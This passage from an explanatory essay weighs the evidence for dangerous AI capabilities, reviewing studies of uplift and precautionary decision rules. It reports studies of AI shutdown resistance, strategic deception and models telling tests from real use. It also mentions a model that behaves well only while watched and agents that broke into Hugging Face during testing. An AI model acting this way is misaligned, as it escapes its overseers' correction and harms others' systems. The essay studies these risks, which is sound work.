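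Uuk and colleagues use the phrase to describe the quality and direction of the evidence, although it sounds like a low probability. Similarly, a doctor might say there is only weak evidence for a new drug because the trials were small or badly designed, without implying that the drug probably doesn't work.

Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the property it was supposed to measure, whether it covered all the important aspects of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment (external validity). Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the finding speculative. If a study had no "insufficient" and at least two ratings of "reasonable", its finding made the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on whether the finding was for or against it. With no "insufficient"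 but fewer than two ratings of "reasonable", the property was weakly plausible or weakly implausible. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property into an overall label, which could be weaker than the best study's label if other studies conflicted with it.

They rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible, including strategic deception and resistance to shutdown. They rated self-copying speculative because the two studies of it had conflicting findings. They rated situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, weakly implausible.

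No study received a "reasonable" rating for external validity, so a study could reach one of the stronger labels only by doing well on both other criteria. Only one did. That study found that the models it tested lacked situational awareness, but two weaker studies suggested the opposite, so the overall label for that property stayed at weakly implausible.

These labels are a rough guide at best. Nearly 79% of the individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so they do little to distinguish stronger studies from weaker ones. Uuk and colleagues estimate that stricter raters would have called most of the properties speculative, and that more generous ones might have called strategic deception highly plausible. The label for goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a different goal from the one its developers intended, is based on a single study. The review covers only models available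 up to mid-2025, so it can't show what the agents of 2026 can do.

### When the decisive test would be too dangerous

Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties with high external validity. The most convincing way to test whether an AI system could spread across the internet and survive attempts to remove it would be to release one and try to stop it. Similarly, Hong and colleagues could ask beginners to make a harmless virus, but not one that might start a pandemic.

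Being unable to test a capability ethically doesn't make the existing evidence for it any stronger. If it did, anyone could make a claim more credible by describing a harm too terrible to test for. Someone who estimates from the available evidence that a model has a 5% chance of being able to spread in this way has no reason to raise that estimate after learning that a direct test would be unethical.

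Doctors have reason to be suspicious when a drug company could easily have run a large trial and has no results from one. But if nobody would run an experiment whether or not the danger was real, the lack of a result is not evidence either way. A critic who says that no one has shown an AI system permanently escaping human control is asking for something that researchers could not responsibly produce.

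It is fairer to ask whether researchers have done the best test they safely can. By that standard, many of the weaknesses that Uuk and colleagues found have no excuse. Some experimenters tested only one family of models. In one study of resistance to shutdown, the model could preserve its goal only by doing something harmful, so it may simply have been solving the problem it was given. Researchers could safely repeat that experiment and give the model a harmless way to preserve its goal.

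Testers can also examine parts of a dangerous process separately. One experiment, run on an isolated network, might test whether a model can copy its own files, and another might test whether it can earn money to rent computers. Uuk and colleagues caution that abilities may reinforce one another, so separate tests can understate the danger. Separate tests can also overstate it, because a model that can do each step may still fail to do them all in order.

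The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in tests in 1992, so its weapons scientists now rely on computer models and experiments too small to set off a nuclear explosion. They can trust these methods because they can check them against more than a thousand earlier tests and a well-understood theory. AI researchers also need substitutes for direct tests, but they have no comparable record or theory to check them against, so they can't be nearly as confident in the results.

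Uuk and colleagues also say that regulators should adjust how much evidence they expect for different kinds of risk. That may be sensible when regulators decide whether to act, but it should not affect how researchers describe the evidence, which is still weak.

### What a better study of uplift would look like

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a common measure that would make studies of harmful uplift easier to compare:

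uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A value of 1 means AI makes no difference, and a value of 5 means people do five times as well with it. The value for the three core tasks in the laboratory trial is the 0.79 given above. The earlier studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list reported values from 0.94 to 2.5. Most of those studies asked people to plan an attack or answer questions on paper, and many had few participants or didn't report how many they had.

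Uplift, the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, can mislead on its own. If AI raises the success rate from one in a thousand to five in a thousand, uplift is 5, and four more people per thousand succeed. If AI raises the rate from 20% to 60%, uplift is only 3, but 400 more people per thousand succeed. Researchers therefore need to report the two success rates along with the ratio.

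When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio of assisted to unassisted success rates is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of an entirely new ability. But in a small study, the lack of unaided successes may be due to chance. If one beginner in ten could succeed unaided, a group of ten would still contain no successes about 35% of the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to compare people alone, people with AI and AI alone. Testing AI alone would show whether the people using it contributed anything or just passed on its answers, as some of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study may have done. For laboratory work, this would require robots or a simulation. Turner describes a simulated test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms.

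Another problem with harmless substitutes is that doing well on a safe task may not predict doing well on a dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as the expertise, time and materials they require, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. This could show that a substitute predicts uplift on other safe tasks, but researchers would still have to assume that it does the same for the dangerous task, which they can't test.

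A study also needs enough participants. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large an effect would be worrying, then recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, detecting a doubling would take about 500 people per group by a standard formula, roughly seven times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Detecting a fivefold increase would take about 50 per group.

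The laboratory trial is more informative than its low success rates suggest. Its confidence interval for uplift ends at 2.62, below the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold effect for the beginners, models and eight-week period it tested, though it can't rule out a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend stating results as a limit on how large the effect could be, because readers easily mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference".

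*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work rather than aim for statistical precision. Such detail is useful, and Hong and colleagues learned more from the steps their participants completed than from nine successes. But a company deciding whether to release a model also needs some estimate of how much the model would help an attacker, which description alone can't provide.

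Trials of beginners also leave out the people most likely to succeed. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told The Guardian, according to Digi24, that AI can amplify existing expertise. A trained biologist might gain more from AI than a beginner because she can tell good advice from bad, or she might gain less because she needs less help. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, since these will be harder to design.

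Trials are also slow. The participants in Massachusetts finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, after companies had released newer models. GovAI recommends running trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests. Vaccaro and colleagues hope researchers will eventually be able to predict uplift from a new model's test scores and save trials for the models that look most worrying. That would give AI researchers something closer to the theory that physicists had, but it would take many more trials than anyone has run.

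## How likely and how severe must a hypothetical harm be to deserve preventive attention?

Governments and companies must decide how to handle AI models long before anyone has run enough trials to say how dangerous they are. A common approach is to compare the burden of a precaution with the damage it would prevent on average. This requires at least a rough estimate of the probability of harm, and many people doubt that anyone can make one for the worst harms from AI. Philosophers have proposed other standards for such cases, most of them versions of the precautionary principle.

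### Comparing a measure's cost with the loss it prevents

On average, a preventive measure is worth its cost when:

p × r × L > C

A preventive measure's expected benefit exceeds its cost when p is greater than C ÷ (r × L), where p is the probability of the harm without the measure, r is the share of that risk the measure removes, and L is the loss if the harm happens. C is the cost of the measure, including any benefits people give up because of it.

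Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would cost $1 trillion. A rule that makes developers test their models costs $100 million and removes 20% of the risk, so it is worth the money if the probability of the disaster is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A restriction on building such models costs $100 billion and removes 80% of the risk, so it is worth the money only if the probability is above 12.5%, or one in eight.

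If the probability is 1%, the testing rule costs $100 million and saves $2 billion on average, while the restriction costs $100 billion and saves $8 billion on average. Someone can therefore believe the danger is real and consistently support the testing rule but oppose the restriction. The probability at which a harm starts to deserve prevention depends on the measure being considered.

Because the testing rule is also available, the restriction is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above about 16.7%, rather than 12.5%. Compared with the testing rule, the restriction removes a further 60% of the original risk for a further $99.9 billion. Comparing a drastic measure only with doing nothing makes it look better than it should.

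Investigating a harm can make sense at a much lower probability than restricting a technology. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has an ability that would make the trillion-dollar disaster 40% likely, and that without this ability there is no risk. The overall probability is 4%, too low to justify the restriction. But if a study confirmed the ability, the restriction would prevent $320 billion in expected damage at a cost of $100 billion, a net gain of $220 billion. Since there is a 10% chance of that result, a completely reliable study would be worth up to $22 billion, provided it finished in time for the regulator to act. Real studies are less reliable, but they also cost far less than $22 billion.

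The formula leaves out who bears the risk and who benefits. A developer may profit from releasing a model while strangers bear most of the danger. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes this complaint in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), where she compares technology executives to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis. A preventive measure that fails the formula's test on total costs might still be fair to the people it protects.

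### Whether anyone knows the probability

Published estimates of how likely the worst outcomes are differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

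More recent estimates still differ. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. Harford also describes a new project in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The differences in outcome and date explain only part of the gap between these forecasts.

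Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that such numbers should not guide policy at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Another is to use a model, as astronomers do when they use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

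A forecaster's good track record doesn't solve the problem, because it provides little evidence of accuracy on rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She therefore overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing that she was worse. In 2026 they republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* and wrote in a preface that current estimates are no more rigorous.

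The law professor Matthew Tokson replies that experts are not inventing their estimates. His article for the legal website Lawfare, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), breaks human extinction from AI into steps that have partial precedents. AI already beats people at some tasks, AI systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. He suggests estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results.

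Dividing the estimate into steps makes the reasoning easier to check, but it doesn't make the answer much more certain. If the probability of each of three steps is between 10% and 50%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%. The most uncertain step is whether people will lose control of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that animal extinctions are evidence about it.

Forecasts have another defect as estimates of p, which is the probability of the disaster if governments do not take the preventive measure. A forecaster may give a low figure because she expects governments to prevent the disaster. A commenter on the 2024 essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If people were sure to deflect it, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be absurd.

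Precise probabilities are often unnecessary, however. If estimates for the trillion-dollar disaster ranged from 0.25% to 12%, as the AI experts' estimates for extinction did, everyone in that range would favour the testing rule and nobody would favour the restriction, despite an almost fiftyfold difference in their figures. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a survey of researchers in which the middle half of answers, for extinction or an extreme loss of human power, ran from 1% to 25%. With that spread for the trillion-dollar disaster, whether the government should favour the restriction would depend on whose estimate it believed.

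Doubts about whether anyone can estimate the probability of harm also apply to people who oppose restrictions. Someone who says that a restriction isn't worth its drawbacks is claiming that the probability is below some level, or that the restriction wouldn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about which way a policy would move it. They reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That may be a good view of how governments should treat citizens, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

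### Speculative risks

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and research could find out. By this definition, the asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and the 2% reflected their imprecise measurements. Better measurements then showed that it would miss. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk in this sense. If an analyst puts its chance in the next decade at 10%, more observation will not help much, because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet.

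Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals speculative in the same sense. The best-known example is an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes over the world to do it. They object that nobody would give such a system much power. If a robot sent out for paperclips stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a good argument about a system that takes orders too literally, but it is less convincing about one that behaves well only while people are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect developers to get better at detecting that too.

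Astronomers were right to spend telescope time on the asteroid YR4, even though the risk was speculative. Research is especially valuable when a risk may turn out to be either serious or zero, as in the $22 billion study. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recalls that in 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might set off a nuclear reaction throughout the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose heat faster than the reaction could produce it, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

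The risk from AI is harder to assess because people still disagree about what result would show that AI could not escape human control, whereas the physicists knew which calculation would answer their question. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes a related point about asteroids, where enough measurements will bring observers to the same answer whatever they believed at the start. The risk from AI also depends on what companies decide to build and how carefully they run it, so even perfect knowledge of today's models would leave some uncertainty about human decisions, as there is with nuclear war.

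A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal rejects "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. It recommends examining the specific ways a catastrophe could happen, and it argues that extinction is the wrong thing to measure. For example, a RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, but such a war might still kill hundreds of millions of people. Preventing it would be worth a great deal even if humanity would survive it.

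The essay is less convincing about recent incidents. It compares tests of AI models to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to its limits to learn how it fails, and points out that every prominent incident involved a model in training or under test. But if a prototype crashes into someone's house, the crash also shows that the test itself was unsafe, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

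Anyone examining routes to catastrophe must still judge how likely each one is. Harford suggests that smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths or a billion pounds, could help with these estimates because people can observe them. Astronomers use small impacts to estimate the likelihood of large ones, but they have physics to connect the two. Nobody has shown a comparable relationship between billion-dollar thefts and trillion-dollar disasters.

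### The three parts of a precautionary rule

If the probabilities are unknown and every outcome is treated as equally likely, the estimated chance of disaster depends on how the outcomes are divided. With two outcomes, "disaster" and "no disaster", it is 50%. Counting a cyberattack and a pandemic as separate disasters raises it to 67% without any new evidence. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for the wider mistake of treating the world like a casino, where players know the odds.

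The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting without such numbers. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version has the same structure (Turner and Hartzell, 2004, *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*). A damage condition describes the harm, a knowledge condition sets how much evidence is needed, and a remedy states what to do. The two most quoted versions come from the United Nations' 1992 conference in Rio de Janeiro and the 1998 Wingspread Conference, a meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists. Manson constructed a more extreme version, the "catastrophe principle", to criticise it.

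| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | "Serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to human health or the environment | Cause and effect "not fully established" | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
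| Catastrophe principle | A catastrophe | It is merely possible | Take whatever precaution would avoid it |

Turner and Hartzell point out that the Rio wording rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but requires nothing else. An AI company that skipped safety tests because they were expensive would still comply. The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the wording as a rule about how to decide. A government that refuses to act until it has reliable probabilities, when no one can produce them, is treating uncertainty as a reason for inaction. This constraint matters because asbestos makers, for instance, benefited for years from the lack of final proof that their product caused lung disease.

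The Wingspread Statement requires more but is vague about the details. Turner and Hartzell complain that it calls for precautions without specifying who should take them or pay for them. It also does not define a "threat of harm". If the slightest hint of harm is enough, every activity counts as a threat, but if strong evidence is necessary, the rule no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was written for.

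According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, shifting the burden of proof means that a company must show its product is safe to some agreed standard before it goes ahead. The company doesn't have to prove the product completely safe, which would be impossible. One advantage is that the company then has a reason to look for problems. If the law instead presumes that a model is safe until someone proves otherwise, its developer may prefer not to run a test that could reveal problems.

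The economist Alan Randall argues that stronger evidence and a more serious threat justify a more powerful remedy. He also sets a lower bar for remedies that are likely to produce new evidence. This favours a testing rule over a ban of equal cost, because the tests show whether the danger is real, which a ban may not do.

Randall's rule resembles the expected-cost test without the numbers. A regulator can use it to conclude that a 32-step attack by Mythos Preview in a simulation deserves a stronger response than a rumour, but not to decide whether the attack justifies a restriction costing $100 billion. People who wanted the principle because they could not calculate still have to weigh the same factors by judgement.

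### Preparing for the worst case

Some philosophers have looked for a more definite rule in decision theory. One such rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose one investment will return $7 if the economy does well and $6 if it does badly, while another will return $15 or $5. An investor following maximin would choose the first, since $6 is more than $5, even if the economy had a 99% chance of doing well, which is plainly too cautious.

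The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases that meet certain conditions, which he takes from John Rawls. The probabilities must be unknowable, or any estimates of them very insecure. The people deciding must care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the options they reject must be ones that could have unacceptable outcomes. The outcomes they consider must also be realistic. Gardiner's example is insurance, which people buy to avoid ruin even though most never make a large claim.

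Tokson argues that AI is a prime case for maximin because its future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. This argument does not show that AI meets all of Gardiner's conditions for using maximin. Human extinction is unacceptable, and the expert surveys give some reason to consider it a realistic possibility. But Tokson also says that experts can estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Maximin is designed for people who have no such estimates, so the better the estimates are, the less it is needed.

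The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Many people care a great deal about what AI might add to their lives, such as new medicines, and Tokson mentions lost benefits only in passing. The safe option also has to be acceptable, and it might not be if restricting AI left hospitals and power companies unable to find flaws in their own software. His argument works better for modest rules that give up few benefits. The bill he defended, California's SB 1047, would have imposed basic safety requirements on the most advanced models without banning them.

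However, even modest rules are hard to justify under maximin. Suppose a testing rule costs $100 million and removes 20% of the risk. The disaster is still possible, so the worst outcome with the rule is the disaster plus the $100 million, which is worse than the disaster alone. The rule therefore fails under maximin. Tokson's real point seems to be that regulation makes catastrophe less likely, which is sensible, but that argument compares probabilities rather than worst cases.

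A precaution can also produce the worst case. Hansson gives the example of a dying lake. Some scientists think a chemical treatment will save it, others think it will recover without treatment, and others think it will die either way. The treatment harms animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5, treating the lake could lead to a loss of 17, while leaving it alone could lead to a loss of at most 12. Leaving it alone is therefore the maximin choice.

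A rival rule, minimax regret, compares choices by how much worse each could turn out than the best choice would have been. Treating the lake unnecessarily gives a regret of 5, and letting it die when treatment would have saved it gives a regret of 7, so this rule favours treatment. Hansson thinks leaving the lake alone is the truly precautionary choice, while other writers prefer minimax regret because it counts lost benefits. People who agree that they should be careful can therefore disagree about which action is careful.

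*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) tries to rescue worst-case reasoning by basing it on an aversion to risk instead of a dislike of unknown odds, so that it can apply even when probabilities are known. If a house worth $300,000 has a 0.3% chance of burning down in a year, the expected loss is $900, yet many owners would reasonably pay $1,200 to insure it. A government similarly averse to the risk of a national disaster could adopt a preventive measure even when the disaster's probability is somewhat below the break-even point. That seems a more promising way to give weight to catastrophe than considering only the worst case.

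### Whether precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle is self-defeating. If governments must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, they must also prevent the risks that regulation creates. The principle therefore forbids giving Mythos Preview to everyone, which might help criminals break into a hospital. It also forbids withholding the model, which might leave the hospital's own staff unable to find the flaw that the criminals use.

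Defenders reply that hardly anyone proposes a principle this strong. Most versions concern serious harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Sunstein himself supports a narrower principle for catastrophes. His objection still matters because supporters of a precaution often examine the danger they fear much more closely than the danger the precaution might create.

Steel's version of the precautionary principle accounts for this objection with two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the principle must not recommend a measure it would also forbid. Efficiency means that people should choose the least costly of the measures that pass this test. In his procedure, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people first choose a level of safety and define harm as a failure to reach it. They then find the weakest standard of evidence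 under which the principle doesn't forbid the measure it recommends.

Suppose a government adopts a rule to prevent any AI-related incident that costs more than $1 billion. If an imaginable story counts as evidence, the rule forbids both releasing and withholding Mythos Preview, because anyone can invent a billion-dollar disaster that follows from either. The government therefore needs a higher standard, which might require a demonstrated ability and a credible account of how someone would use it to cause the damage. A public release could meet that standard, given the model's performance in tests and the amount of unpatched software. If nobody can give an equally well-supported account of how withholding the model would lead to a billion-dollar loss, the rule can support withholding it. If limited access for selected defenders is as safe and costs less, it is the more efficient choice.

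Steel's procedure answers Sunstein's objection because it selects an option instead of forbidding them all. But much of the disagreement then shifts to which safety level to choose. A government that wants to prevent every billion-dollar incident will accept measures that would seem wasteful to one content to prevent trillion-dollar incidents. The cheapest effective measure also may not be worth its price. If the only measure that reached the chosen level cost $100 billion, efficiency alone would give no reason to reject it.

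### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

The expected-cost test has a different weakness. A large enough L makes p × r × L greater than any cost, however small p is. Some people count every life that extinction would prevent, including lives that might be lived millions of years from now. If there could be 10 million billion such lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Removing this risk would then seem as valuable as saving 10,000 people for certain.

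In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this problem with a story called *Pascal's Mugging*. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. In the story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with much more than it contains. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, so the mugger keeps increasing the promised reward until it outweighs the doubt, and Pascal hands over the wallet. A rule for deciding which harms deserve preventive attention should not let anyone win an argument by describing a bigger disaster.

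Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about AI extinction to Pascal's wager. The comparison fits people who say that any chance of extinction, however small, should outweigh everything else, but not someone who believes the chance is 1% or 10%. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone means an expected 80 million deaths, without counting future generations. People take precautions against dangers much less likely than 1%, such as house fires. The main question about a 1% estimate is whether it has any basis, which the comparison to Pascal's wager doesn't address.

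Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle is that any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. Stopping AI research might prevent a disaster, or it might prevent the discovery that would have stopped a pandemic. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, there is an equally good argument against taking it. This resembles an old reply to Pascal's wager, that for all anyone knows, there is a God who punishes people who believe in order to avoid punishment. Manson's objection no longer works once there is better evidence for one possibility than for the other.

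Ignoring probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million, can miss a large risk because people can divide it into small ones. If a company exposed 300 million people to a separate one-in-two-million chance of death, each person's risk would fall below the cut-off, but about 150 people would die. A cut-off might work if it applied to the combined risk from everything of the same kind, though somebody would then have to decide what counts as the same kind.

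In *Decision Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996), Hansson asks what makes a possibility worth taking seriously. He imagines that building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead, through some unforeseeable chain of events, to nuclear war. Not building it might do the same, and there is no reason to think either more likely, so the possibility should not affect the decision. He contrasts this with introducing a new species into an ecosystem, where people can't predict exactly what will happen but have good reason to expect more trouble from introducing the species than from not introducing it.

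That asymmetry is the most important of Hansson's tests. He also gives more weight to a possibility if the activity is new, if its effects might have no limit in space or time, and if it interferes with a complex system in balance. These features suggest that past experience is a poor guide, or that a mistake would be hard to contain. They don't show how probable the harm is, and Hansson doesn't claim they do.

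Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet does fairly well on these tests. Such agents are new, a botnet could spread worldwide, and many essential services depend on the internet. The Hugging Face break-in is also a reason to think that running capable agents carelessly is more dangerous than isolating them properly. The warning that a holiday-planning chatbot might start a war is more like the story about the bridge. The chatbot is new too, but nobody has described how it could start a war in a way that is more plausible than a story in which it prevents one.

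The philosopher David Resnik uses a similar standard, recommending reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. In his view, a threat can be plausible even if the harm seems very unlikely, but it needs scientific arguments in its favour, such as a precedent or a close analogy. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international politics, sets a lower standard, arguing that an AI catastrophe would be so severe that it is worth discussing even if the odds are minuscule. This is easy to accept because discussion takes little effort, but the same reasoning would not justify an expensive ban.

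### Where the standards agree and where they part

Suppose that a botnet like the one Amodei described would do $500 billion of damage, and that a rule requiring developers to isolate their most capable agents during tests would cost $50 million and remove 10% of the risk. The rule would pay for itself if the probability of such a botnet was above 0.1%. These figures are invented, but they show why almost every standard would support such a rule. There is a credible route to serious harm, and the rule gives up few benefits and doesn't create a comparable danger. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably support something like it, since they favour policies that help even if the feared catastrophe could never happen. Strict maximin is the odd exception, because a botnet would still be possible.

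Suppose that pausing the development of such agents would cost $100 billion and remove half the risk. The expected-cost test would require a probability of harm above 40%, or somewhat lower for a government especially averse to disasters. Wingspread would require developers to show that going ahead was safe enough. Gardiner's rule would favour the pause only if it prevented the worst case and people cared little about what they would lose by pausing. Steel would first look for a cheaper measure that reached the same level of safety, and ask whether the pause would leave defenders exposed to attackers who had not paused. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

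Better evidence about botnets could settle part of this disagreement. If tests showed that current agents could not survive on defended computers, the threat would be less plausible and the expected benefit of the pause would be smaller. If tests showed that they could survive, most of the standards would support the pause more strongly. But no test of an AI model can show how much freedom or medical progress people should give up for safety, or whether the company or the public should bear the burden of proof.

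## Is it better to act early or to wait for evidence of harm?

Governments have to choose rules for AI while people still disagree about how dangerous it is. A legislature that acts early may write rules against a danger that never appears, while one that waits will know more, but by then people may depend on the technology too heavily to change it. Californians argued about this in 2024 over the bill SB 1047, and the events of 2026 make it possible to check some of their predictions.

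### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Waiting for evidence of harm can make a harmful product harder to remove, as happened with leaded petrol. When it went on sale in 1923, few engines needed it. Health experts warned in 1925 that the exhaust might slowly poison the public, but they couldn't prove it. By the time the evidence was strong, refineries and car makers had designed their products around leaded petrol, and the United States took more than twenty years to end its use in ordinary cars.

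Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and institutions that people can correct easily, then looking hard for mistakes, rather than having governments forbid a technology until someone proves it safe. On that view, an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers is preferable to one that people can download.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting also doesn't guarantee better evidence, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Several companies faced this dilemma in 2025, when their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They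 released the models with extra safeguards.

Waiting for clear evidence is safe only if legislators can then pass a law and put it into effect before serious harm occurs. Suppose tests in January show that a model can do something very dangerous, and criminals are likely to have an equally good model by October. A law that takes a year would come three months too late. If the legislature had already drafted the rules and hired inspectors, it might need only four months. Preparing to act is therefore an alternative to both regulating at once and doing nothing.

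### California's SB 1047

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, describes SB 1047 as an attempt to deal with severe risks pre-emptively. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

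In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers*, Bengio (2024) called the bill, SB 1047, technically sound and urgently needed. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it after the legislature adopted some of its suggestions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, which was written by a supporter of the bill.

Opponents objected that no one had observed the harms. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, and several colleagues urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill. They wrote that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind it described. Newsom vetoed it in September and said that California's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

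Lofgren was right that no model had caused mass casualties, but the bill's supporters had not claimed otherwise. The bill was aimed at future models and wouldn't have applied to any model then available to the public, so the harmlessness of existing models was weak evidence against it. Her letter would have been more persuasive if she had shown that more capable models were also unlikely to be dangerous, or that nobody could yet write useful rules for them.

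Newsom's position was closer to the second of these arguments. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, regardless of where people would use them, although small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

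### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gave a more careful argument against SB 1047 in *The Timing of AI Regulation*. He thought evidence of catastrophic risk might appear soon. If it did, legislators could write a more precise law, and the federal government would probably act. He considered the federal government better suited to the job than California.

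Ball argued that waiting would be disastrous only if three conditions were all met. Models would have to jump suddenly from doing little harm to being capable of catastrophe. They would have to lack proper controls, either because someone had released them openly or because their developers were careless. And governments would have to remain indifferent while this happened, probably over six to 18 months. He found the sudden jump fairly believable and the other two conditions unlikely.

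Separating these conditions is useful, but a person can support early action without believing that all three will probably hold. If the jump has a probability of 50%, poor control 30% and government indifference 20%, and the three are independent, the chance of all three is 3%. A 3% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would be more than enough to justify a cheap testing rule. Ball also assumed that government action would come in time. His example was the pandemic, when the US government took drastic steps within weeks, but the virus had already spread and more than a million Americans died.

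By 2026, events had tested each of Ball's three conditions to some extent. He did not regard Mythos Preview as a sudden jump, writing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that its hacking ability was about what close observers expected from a model of its size. He had been too optimistic about control. In 2024 he expected companies that keep their models private to notice and stop misuse, but OpenAI noticed its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face only after it had ended. However, Ball had been thinking mainly about malicious customers, and OpenAI was testing these agents itself.

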